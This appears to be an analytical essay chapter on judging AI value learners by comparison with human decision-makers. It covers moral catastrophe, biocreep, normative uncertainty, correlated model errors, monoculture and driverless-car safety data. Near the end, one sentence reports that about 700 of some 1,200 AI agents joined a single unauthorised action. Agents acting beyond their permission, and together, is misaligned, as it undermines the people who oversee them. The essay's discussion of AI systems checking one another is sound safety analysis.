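In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that modern Western societies are probably committing a serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Almost every other society has done so, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were good. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that the present generation is the first to get everything right.

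A Roman value learner trained on the rulings of good magistrates might convict fewer innocent people and settle disputes faster than an average magistrate. It would pass the comparison while still sending slaves to the mines. Roman judges in a blind vote probably wouldn't have objected to those sentences.

Williams also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident, for each of 15 practices, that it is not a moral catastrophe. The practices might include legal abortion, the high rate of imprisonment and the neglect of world poverty. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams thinks this figure is too high, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance of making none would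 be only 25%. But moral mistakes may also occur together, because many judgments come from one outlook. If all 15 judgments were right or wrong together, the chance that all are right would be 95%. The argument gives good reason to suspect a grave error, but it can't establish how likely one is.

Williams writes for moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and he accepts that a non-realist can escape the argument. People who think values are constructed may escape part of it. However, some catastrophes rest on factual mistakes, such as Williams's example of the belief in a Jewish conspiracy. Others continue because nobody includes the victims when reconciling people's values. Adding the slaves' values to the admissible ones would reveal that the Roman learner and the magistrate both treat slaves terribly, which the difference between their scores conceals.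 The learner still would not fail, because it treats slaves no worse than the magistrate does.

The best reply is that a pass means only that the learner is the better of two available options. Rejecting the learner in Rome would leave slavery in place and more innocent people in prison. This reply works as long as the learner doesn't make reform harder. Williams recommends that a society that suspects itself of an unidentified wrong should treat intellectual progress as urgent and stay flexible, so it can change quickly once it finds the mistake. At the food bank, the staff can talk the dispatcher out of a habit in a week. If changing the learner's weights takes a contractor and three months, the board should count that against the learner, even if its plans are better today.

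### Does the learner inherit people's faults?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, warn that fitting a system to observed human behaviour builds the faults of the observations into the system, where they are hard to separate from the rest of what it learned. More data often doesn't help. If the most overstretched pantries have no time to answer the learner's questions, the data will still lack their answers after ten thousand more come in from other pantries.

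People also make choices that break rules they accept. Most people agree that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, a rule called transitivity, but many experiments have found people choosing in circles. The dispatcher might pick the shelter over the school, the school over the pantry, and the pantry over the shelter. Rodemann and colleagues think that such circles usually come from losing track, not from unusual values. They describe a program that works out what follows from each answer and never asks about it. Once the dispatcher has put the shelter above the school and the school above the pantry, the program ranks the shelter above the pantry.

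The resulting ranking is always consistent, but if the dispatcher chooses in circles, the ranking depends on which questions came first. If the program had first asked her to choose between the school and the pantry, and then between the pantry and the shelter, the shelter would have ended up last instead of first. The program would have partly constructed her values by choosing the order of its questions.

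In a case study, Rodemann and colleagues compared two ways of picking each next word with GPT-2 XL, an early language model. One method's text resembled human writing more closely, scoring 87 against 83 on a standard measure. The other method scored higher, 90 against 82, on a measure that combines coherence with variety. Human evaluators preferred the second method's text, 66% of them for coherence and 59% for fluency. The model is very old, so the numbers matter little now, but the result illustrates that people don't always prefer the output that most resembles their own. This is slightly awkward for the case against observing people, because the evidence for the better measure comes from observing what people preferred.

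A learner can drop the faults of the people it learned from, but comparing it with them won't reveal the faults it kept. If the dispatcher and the learner both neglect families who work nights, comparing them will show no difference on that point. The board needs evidence from a source independent of both, such as a survey of hungry households by someone outside the food bank.

Rodemann and colleagues prefer to align systems with explicit principles that people agree on in advance. This would remove many inconsistencies, but consistent preferences can still be immoral. A slave-owner's preferences, for example, can be perfectly transitive. Principles with more moral content could exclude slavery, but people would have to agree on them first. Rodemann and colleagues concede that learning from observed preferences can work well for clearly defined tasks, and they recommend a middle ground between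 the two approaches.

### Human values with more than human power

A dispatcher who favours her cousin's pantry does limited damage. Her deputy notices, other managers complain, and eventually she retires. Courts, rivals and death also limit more powerful people. Some human values may be tolerable only because of these limits, so a learner with the same values but fewer limits could be much worse than the person it replaced.

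Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, adds that human values may stop working properly under such conditions. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect people's values to be more reliable. An AI system that faithfully served its users could give them power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. While sincerely trying to help, it could also invent irresistible new addictions or produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai accepts that some of this would happen without AI, but expects AI to make it worse. The argument is an analogy and doesn't estimate the danger, but it means that a person's good behaviour with ordinary power is weak evidence of how the same values would work with much more.

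Checks on decisions can matter more than the quality of the decisions. Suppose 200 food banks each have a dispatcher who makes one serious mistake a year. Each mistake does 10 points of harm a day until it is corrected. The dispatcher's deputy knows the routes and corrects it in five days, so the harm totals 200 × 10 × 5, or 10,000 points a year. A single learner then takes over all 200 food banks and makes half as many mistakes. Nobody else plans deliveries any more, so each mistake lasts 30 days, and the harm triples to 100 × 10 × 30, or 30,000 points a year. To break even, the learner would have to make one sixth as many mistakes as the dispatchers. A fair comparison therefore has to include the checks on both the learner and the humans.

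People may be able to build new checks. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that some AI systems could critique, supervise and even rewrite others, so that human interests prevail even if no single system is safe on its own. If a second system found each of the learner's mistakes within a day, the harm in the example would fall to 1,000 points, a tenth of what the dispatchers caused. That depends on the second system detecting mistakes that the learner missed.

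It also takes time to find out which checks work. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per distance travelled by a factor of roughly 100. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that existing institutions alone can't ensure safety, because AI develops and makes decisions much faster than institutions adapt. If checks take time to improve and AI outpaces institutions, a learner's power should grow no faster than people's ability to correct it. The food banks could set a bar that rises in stages.

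| What the learner may do | Who can correct it | What it must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest plans | The dispatcher, before any van leaves | Its plans are about as good as hers |
| Dispatch for one food bank | The deputy, within a few days | It makes no more serious mistakes than the dispatcher |
| Dispatch for all 200 | A central team, within 30 days | It makes at most one sixth as many |
| Close pantries permanently | Nobody | No record is enough, and people keep this decision |

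The higher requirements are harder to test. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a learner makes less than one sixth of a mistake a year, or one every six years, requires about 18 years without a mistake at one food bank. All 200 food banks could together reach 18 years in about five weeks, but only by giving the learner the power that the test was supposed to justify. A trial at 20 food banks for a year would be a reasonable compromise, provided that their deputies stay in practice.

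### Passing every test while getting worse

A comparative standard can also slip a little with each comparison, a problem that statisticians call biocreep when it happens in drug trials. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is no more than a fixed margin worse than an existing one. This makes sense when the new drug is cheaper or has milder side effects. Suppose the existing drug cures 70% of patients, 50% recover without treatment, and the margin is 5 points. A drug that cures 65% passes. Researchers compare the next drug with that one, and it passes with 60%. Two approvals later, doctors are prescribing a drug that does nothing, even though researchers ran every trial honestly.

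The same can happen to a learner that its developers replace every few months. If each version may be 2% worse than the last, ten replacements can reduce performance to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the original. The latest version could then perform well below the dispatcher that the first version beat.

This is the worst case, however, and new versions aren't always as bad as the board allows. Suppose each proposed version is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 points worse to 4 points better than the last, and the board rejects any that is more than 2 points worse. The accepted versions are on average 1 point better, so ten replacements gain about 10 points. Creep becomes likely when the proposals tend to be worse, for example because each version is cheaper to run. If they range from 4 points worse to no change, the accepted versions are on average 1 point worse, so ten replacements lose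 about 10 points. A board that allows a margin because the new version saves money should therefore expect some creep.

The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original comparator as well as with its predecessor. The board could instead allow a total loss of 2% over ten versions, or about 0.2% each, but detecting a difference one-tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as much data. Comparing with the original requires less data but is possible only while the original is available. The food bank can keep an old version of the software, but the dispatcher will leave, and her old records don't cover new pantries.

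The food bank could keep human dispatchers on a few routes permanently. If they handled 5% of its 1,000 tonnes a year and lost 12% of that share, compared with 9% under the learner, the food bank would waste an extra 1.5 tonnes a year. That seems a small loss in exchange for an up-to-date comparison with humans and people who still know how to do the job. But the dispatchers may gradually pick up the learner's habits, and so may the staff who vote on the plans.

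### Can a better decision settle too much?

Legal scholars disagree about whether people have a right to a human decision. Defenders of machine decision-making often reply that complaints about bias or dignity support only a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls these replies Better Decision Arguments, and they are close to the comparative standard. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar whom Cox discusses, deliberately chooses a modest comparator, the average person whom the machine would replace.

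Cox objects that these arguments assume people know what "better" means, when they may have normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. This differs from disagreement because one person deciding alone can have it. It also differs from the problem of getting a machine to do what people want, because someone with all the facts and a perfectly obedient car could still be unsure whether it should hit one pedestrian to avoid hitting five.

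Designers often pick the moral view they find most plausible and build it into the learner. Cox identifies two errors in this approach, and a dominance test would catch one of them. Suppose the board is 51% confident that two delivery plans are equally acceptable, and 49% confident that only the first is. A learner built on the more likely view might choose the second plan, even though the first is acceptable on both views.

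The other error is to ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the board is 90% confident that food should go wherever need is greatest, and 10% confident that the board must also keep its promises. It has promised a crate to a shelter, and a slightly needier pantry now asks for that crate.

| | If only need matters (90%) | If promises bind too (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | Minor mistake, cost 1 | No mistake | 0.9 |
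| Break the promise | No mistake | Grave mistake, cost 30 | 3.0 |

A learner that follows only the more likely view will break the promise, even though keeping it is less bad on average. Cox warns that this average may be impossible to calculate in practice, because rival moral theories may have no common scale on which to compare a badness score of 1 with a score of 30. She doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

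Cox instead asks how many decisions to settle at once, which she calls the scope of choice. A driver should decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because there is no time to think on the road. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but a car that ignores the difference might still be safer overall if kangaroos are rare. Courts, however, exist partly to deal with hard cases, and a judge can wait for the details of each one. She therefore thinks a machine with a fixed objective suits driving better than judging, whatever its average performance.

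The objection is stronger if values are constructed, although Cox doesn't put it in those terms. The food bank's staff argue every few weeks about the pantry that phones most often, and they form their view of loyalty partly through these arguments. A learner with a fixed weight on loyalty could make every plan slightly better, judged by the staff's current votes, but also end the arguments.

But people settle questions in advance too. The dispatcher's habit is already a rule, and nobody voted for it. Postponing the question doesn't help, because the crate has to go somewhere this afternoon. A learner doesn't need a fixed answer. Cox discusses newer designs in which a machine is uncertain about its objective, acts cautiously and asks questions. She accepts that such machines might be appropriate even in courts, as long as they stay in conversation with people. The food bank's learner could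 compare its plans under several moral views and ask the staff only when the views disagree. If that happened in 8 of 100 deliveries, the staff would still make the difficult decisions but avoid most of the work. The learner would still miss any moral view that nobody had included.

### Choosing a stronger comparator

The obvious way to fix a weak comparator is to choose a stronger one. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in their position, then adjust for how they differ from such a person. A model using this test would aim well above the average person Volokh has in mind.

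A higher comparator isn't always a better guide to a decision. Suppose the food bank's best planner loses 8% of the food but can work only one weekday in five, and the others lose 13%, for an average of 12%. A learner that loses 9% does worse than the best planner, but if it took over only the other four days, the food bank's total loss would fall from 12% to 8.8%. If the board rejected the learner in favour of a planner who isn't available on those days, it would make the mistake Demsetz described.

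The comparator also becomes harder to consult as it improves.

| Comparator | How the board can find out what she would decide |
|---|---|
| The average dispatcher | Watch her work |
| The best planner on the staff | Watch several planners for long enough to rule out luck |
| A dispatcher with all the facts and a free morning | Run an exercise |
| An exemplary professional | Ask respected dispatchers, who may disagree |
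| A dispatcher after unlimited reflection | There is no way to find out |

The last row uses the matching standard again. To say that the learner does as well as a perfectly wise dispatcher, the board would need to know what perfect wisdom recommends, which is the target that was missing in the first place. If values are constructed, there may also be several such dispatchers, because the order in which they consider arguments can change their conclusions. Reflection could even make a dispatcher worse, if she reasoned her way out of a reluctance to hurt people that had kept her decent. Cox's title refers to Hercules, Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge and a legal version of the perfectly wise dispatcher. Cox thinks it is dangerous to build him into a machine while people are uncertain what he should do.

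The exemplary professional is a useful comparator as long as people can settle what she would do by pointing to something that exists, such as a code of conduct, a past case or a respected colleague. If they can settle it only by working out what would be truly right, she is no different from Hercules. Even when she is useful, she shares her profession's blind spots, since an exemplary Roman magistrate probably owned slaves. A stronger comparator therefore works well against haste, laziness and favouritism, but poorly against the kind of error that worries Williams.

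### Margins and floors

Requiring the learner to beat the comparator by a margin protects against lucky results, slows biocreep, and can cover the cost of switching. It does little about a comparator with bad values, because the learner can win by a wide margin on everything people measure. The Roman learner, for example, could halve wrongful convictions without changing anything about slavery.

A floor, by contrast, applies however bad the comparator is. But floors protect mainly against wrongs that people already recognise, since Romans who saw nothing wrong with slavery would not have made a rule against it. Williams points out that many possible catastrophes come in opposite pairs, such as too much punishment and too little, and a strict floor against one may push a society towards the other.

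Floors on conduct are also easier to keep than floors on outcomes. The learner can always avoid releasing expired formula, if necessary by sending nothing. It can't always ensure that no pantry waits more than three weeks, because a snowstorm may close the roads. Two floors on outcomes can also conflict, as when one van must choose between two pantries that have both waited 20 days. Anthropic's constitution includes a short list of absolute limits, called hard constraints, on what Claude itself does, so Claude can always respect all of them at once by refusing. But such limits don't require it to prevent a disaster that someone else causes. The board may want both kinds of floor, but it should treat a breach of the three-week limit as a reason to investigate and a release of expired formula as a reason to switch the learner off.

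### When the bar is too high

A demanding standard can also block changes that most people would welcome. Cox quotes a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who point out that a self-driving car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage. Requiring improvement on every dimension has a similar effect. If a good change has a 90% chance of doing no harm on each of ten independent dimensions, it has only a 35% chance of harming none of them.

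A rule that nobody may lose also protects whoever benefits from the current arrangement. It would have kept slavery, because abolition made slave-owners worse off. It would also have blocked the fairer deliveries that Lee and colleagues simulated in Pittsburgh, because the number of donations was fixed and some organisations had to receive fewer. A critic who thinks existing institutions are deeply unjust should therefore be wary of demanding dominance as a safeguard against them.

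Rodemann and colleagues object, on more technical grounds, that when people's rankings conflict, analysts often keep only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. This discards information about how strongly people feel, so a huge gain for thirty pantries can't outweigh a trivial loss for one. Rodemann and colleagues suggest measuring how strong people's preferences are while they answer questions. The food bank could ask managers how much of next week's delivery they would give up to get their way, although a manager with a full storeroom can spare more than one with empty shelves.

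The board could also accept limited losses. It might approve the learner if the worst-served half of the pantries gain and no pantry loses more than 10% of its food. It should measure that 10% from a fixed starting year, because a pantry that loses 10% in each of ten rounds ends up with 35% of what it had.

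## How should a comparison treat errors that humans do not make?

A learner can make fewer mistakes than the dispatcher and still be more dangerous, because its mistakes may be of a different kind. Deputies, phone calls and spare tins in the storeroom exist because people forget things and get tired, so they may all fail to protect against an error that even a tired person would not make.

### Four differences that an average hides

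A learner may fail in situations unlike those it learned from, where a person would cope. Suppose the learner gets 1% of deliveries wrong on ordinary days and a human dispatcher gets 2% wrong. On strange days, such as those after a flood, the learner gets 60% wrong and the dispatcher 10%. If one day in 100 is strange, the learner has the lower overall error rate, 1.6% against 2.1%, but if one day in 20 is strange, the dispatcher does, with 2.4% against 4.0%. The ranking changes when about 2% of days are strange, and nobody knows what next year's share will be. Having the learner ask for help would fix this only if it could tell that a day was strange.

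An average can also hide rare but very large errors. A dispatcher who misplaces a 20-kilogram crate every day loses about 7 tonnes a year. A learner that never misplaces a crate, but sends 30 tonnes to an empty warehouse once every five years, loses an average of 6 tonnes a year. The pantries can cope with a missing crate, but if they receive 1,000 tonnes a year, 30 tonnes is 11 days of deliveries.

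A learner's errors can also affect different people than a human's do. If the dispatcher makes 80 late deliveries a year, spread evenly over 40 pantries, each pantry gets two. A learner might make only 40 late deliveries, all to one pantry whose address is wrong on the map.

The remaining difference is correlated error, a mistake that many decision-makers, or many copies of one system, make at the same time. Such errors matter most when a learner succeeds, because other food banks then buy it.

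### A thousand sites that fail together

Suppose 1,000 sites each have a dispatcher who makes a serious error on 1% of days, independently of the others. Together they make about 10 errors a day. Now suppose one shared model replaces them all, and it errs at every site on 0.5% of days and at none on the rest. It averages 5 errors a day, but about every 200 days it makes 1,000 errors at once.

| Measure | 1,000 dispatchers | One shared model | Better |
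|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 10 | 5 | Model |
| Chance of an error at any one site on a given day | 1% | 0.5% | Model |
| Errors on a typical day | 10 | 0 | Model |
| Average errors on the worst 1% of days | About 19 | 500 | Dispatchers |
| Days with more than 25 errors | Less than one a century | One in 200 | Dispatchers |
| Average errors per day beyond the 50 that a relief crew can fix | Almost 0 | 4.75 | Dispatchers |

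The model is better if 1,000 failures on one day are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one failure. They are probably worse than that, because a family whose pantry is empty can usually try the next one, but not when every pantry is empty. If doubling the failures on a day multiplies the harm by more than about 2.2, instead of 2, the dispatchers do better.

How much worse a shared failure is than many scattered ones depends partly on values, so people may have to construct the answer. Some reasonable ways of scoring harm rank the model below the dispatchers, so it does not dominate them. Yet a site that looks only at its own record has a good reason to switch to the model, because switching halves its own risk.

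A 180-day trial could easily miss the problem, because the chance that the model never fails in that time is 0.995¹⁸⁰, or about 41%. Running the trial at more sites would not help, because they all fail on the same days. If no failure occurred, the developers could report no errors in 180,000 days of work across the sites, but they would have only 180 observations for estimating the risk of a shared failure.

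### Measuring whether two decision-makers make the same mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this overlap with error consistency, or κ. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers agree on a case here if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is the share of cases on which they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. If the learner and the dispatcher each get 90 of 100 deliveries right, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The observed agreement depends on how many deliveries they both get wrong.

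| Their mistakes | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Overlapping | 86 | 8 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Identical | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. But suppose the dispatcher reviews the learner's plans and catches any mistake she wouldn't have made herself. She would catch 9 of its 10 mistakes in the top row, 4 in the middle row and none in the bottom row. The two therefore work well together when κ is low, but her past mistakes are then a poor guide to where the learner will fail.

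Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks that recognise objects in pictures. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of only 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with a very different network that its developers had modelled on the brain. The two networks therefore misclassified largely the same pictures as each other, and these differed from the ones people got wrong. These networks are old, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed later results from the same line of research and confirmed that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people. The data were too limited to rank the individual models.

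The figure of 0.33 also means that people's errors are not independent, so the dispatchers' errors at the thousand sites may not be either. When two decision-makers are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their errors. If the dispatchers' errors were as correlated as those of the people looking at the pictures, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 57 instead of 3, compared with 71 for the shared model. The dispatchers' true correlation is presumably much lower, because the people in the experiment all saw the same pictures, while each dispatcher has her own deliveries to plan. Still, dispatchers may have had the same training or believed the same rumour about a supplier, so a fair comparison has to measure the correlation between their errors too.

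κ needs a correct answer for every case, so the food bank could use it for spoiled milk but not for a disputed trade-off between hunger and waste. For those trade-offs, the board could go back to Cohen's original use and measure how often two decision-makers choose the same plan, without calling either choice a mistake.

### Do different models fail together?

Buying from several companies gives less protection against a shared failure if their models tend to fail on the same days. Suppose two models serve 500 sites each, and each fails on 0.5% of days. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same day about once in 40,000 days, or 110 years. If one fails on half of the days when the other does, both will fail on the same day once every 400 days on average.

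Language models' errors seem to be far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

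Some of this agreement may be harmless. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose the same nearly correct answer. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error. And the study compares models with chance rather than with people, who also fall for the same trick questions. It is still worrying that agreement increases with accuracy, because an institution that always buys the best models may end up with the most similar ones.

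Shared errors also make one AI system less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers to mark other models, the model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. The board therefore can't assume that a second system will find the learner's mistakes just because another company built it.

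More recent work points the same way, with some qualifications. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, about 5%. A statistical model that accounted for how often each pair of models failed together predicted only about 2%. With so few such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the effect disappeared on a set of multiple-choice science questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. That measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure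 Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and that an audit should test how the models behave. Shared failures also occur outside tests. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined a single unauthorised action.

A value learner's most troubling error may be one that all its copies share but that never makes any single day go badly. A thousand human dispatchers who each neglect somebody will probably neglect different people, so a family that one food bank overlooks may get help from the next. But if 1,000 copies of a learner give too little weight to people who work nights, those people can't turn to another food bank for help.

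Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so every firm may have been right to reject a few of them.

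The same study also found advantages in uniformity. In a second simulation, each firm had one job and each applicant could accept only one offer. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher, because the people every firm wanted could choose among offers. Uniformity also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Firms hired the best people when each used its supplier's latest model, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, which suggests that accuracy can be worth some loss of diversity.

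### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Shared algorithms can lower the quality of decisions even if they never fail dramatically. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

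Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In a standard model of ranking errors, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Under this model, a firm's average hire is worth the following.

| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
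|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 they got with their recruiters. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate recruiter would have offered a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with a hiring committee that fills one post and then meets again the next day to rank the remaining candidates from scratch.

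They prove that, at any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms will adopt, even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the other firm has used a less accurate ranking.

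The loss in the example is only half a percent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the loss in several other models of monoculture as an open question. So this effect alone is a weak reason to reject a good learner. But it does show that even if a learner compares favourably with each person individually, a society that uses it everywhere can still do worse than one that doesn't.

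### The evidence from driverless taxis

Automated driving is the largest test so far of a machine against a human benchmark. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from average drivers | Waymo |
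|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| All types, including others | About 1,020 | About 180 |

Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% below the benchmark. Waymo (2026) describes the difference in injury crashes as 841 crashes prevented, but that figure depends on an estimate of how many injury crashes other drivers would have had, as in any comparison with a status quo.

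Waymo has an interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison using crashes that people would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall rate was 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

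This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the same streets. Average drivers are an easy standard to beat, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also tests its software against a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't compare its crash rate with that of real drivers like this because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Crashes also tend to be milder on slower streets, and Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

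The mix of crashes also differs. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in the benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars brake badly, because the counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. But it is a reason to investigate rear-end collisions, which the overall figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would not provide.

Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and more if it had even one.

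Failures shared across a fleet are even harder to account for. Waymo calculates its margins of error with a Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent events, and a software fault that affected every car at once would violate that assumption. Millions of miles without such a fault are reassuring, but they contain far fewer independent tests of the shared software than one might expect from the mileage.

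Waymo's figures also leave out motorways, where it has driven relatively little. *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that the company paused its motorway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data listed no such Waymo incidents in Phoenix. This looks like good practice, because the company withdrew from an unfamiliar situation before crashes made it necessary.

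### A pedestrian under the car

In 2017, a German government ethics commission stated that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". This standard compares total harm. The commission also set limits that apply even if automated driving reduces total harm. For example, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

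A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 tested how far a good overall safety record could protect a company. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible rule after most collisions, but most human drivers who had just hit someone would have got out to look. Other cars with the same software might well have done the same in those circumstances.

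Cruise had to stop operating even though it had claimed, based on its data, a large advantage over human drivers, according to an Autonomous Vehicle International interview with the safety engineer Philip Koopman. The case does not clearly show that people reject machines for making inhuman errors, because California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. But when a shared system drags a pedestrian, the whole fleet may have to stop, ending any benefit it was providing, whereas only the driver loses a licence when a human does the same.

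### Moving risk from one group to another

Koopman thinks a positive balance of risks is necessary but not sufficient. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) adds several conditions, including that automated vehicles must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently.

A system can greatly reduce total harm while shifting risk onto some people. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. With automated cars, 35 die in cars and 35 on foot. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 75%. The pedestrians may never have used the automated cars or had any say in approving them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that research has mostly weighed costs and benefits from the automated vehicle's perspective, and argues for counting them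 for every road user.

Waymo's figures show no such shift between drivers and pedestrians, since its injury crashes with pedestrians are 93% below the benchmark. This answers the most obvious version of Koopman's worry, but the published categories don't separate children from adults, or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so a smaller group could still be worse off.

Koopman raises a separate objection about negligence in the Autonomous Vehicle International interview. He imagines a manufacturer that claims the right to ignore traffic laws because its cars kill half as many people. Nobody lets a human driver run red lights just because she has never had a fatal crash. He also imagines cars that repeatedly hit emergency vehicles because the flashing lights interfere with their software. Even if total deaths fell, that would not excuse the manufacturer for leaving the fault in place when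 it could prevent those crashes.

One can accept all this and still doubt that such cars should be banned. If a system saves 30 lives a year and has a fault that kills two, more people will die if it is banned while engineers fix the fault. Koopman's conditions seem most convincing as reasons to demand repairs, compensation and restrictions on where the cars may drive. They justify a ban when the people who bear the new risk get little of the benefit, or when the fault could suddenly become much more common. Koopman (2024) calls "better than human driver" a starting point, so the comparison can still matter.

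### Limits that don't depend on a forecast

A board that accepts these objections has to track different kinds of error separately. It can often limit the damage the rarest errors would do, even though it can't estimate how often they will happen.

| Kind of error | What the board can record | What it can limit in advance |
|---|---|---|
| In unfamiliar situations | Results of exercises with invented floods, strikes and price shocks | The conditions in which the learner may act alone |
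| Shared by many copies | The largest number of sites that failed on one day | The share of sites that run the same model |
| Rare but very large | The biggest loss that a single order could have caused | The tonnes that one order may move without approval |
| Falling on different people | Results for each pantry and each group of recipients | The loss that any one group may suffer |

Reporting errors in separate groups leaves the board less certain about each group, because each contains fewer cases than the total. IIHS could say little about Austin for this reason, and Waymo gives the same reason for not dividing its results by software version. The board should therefore separate errors only where a difference would change what it does.

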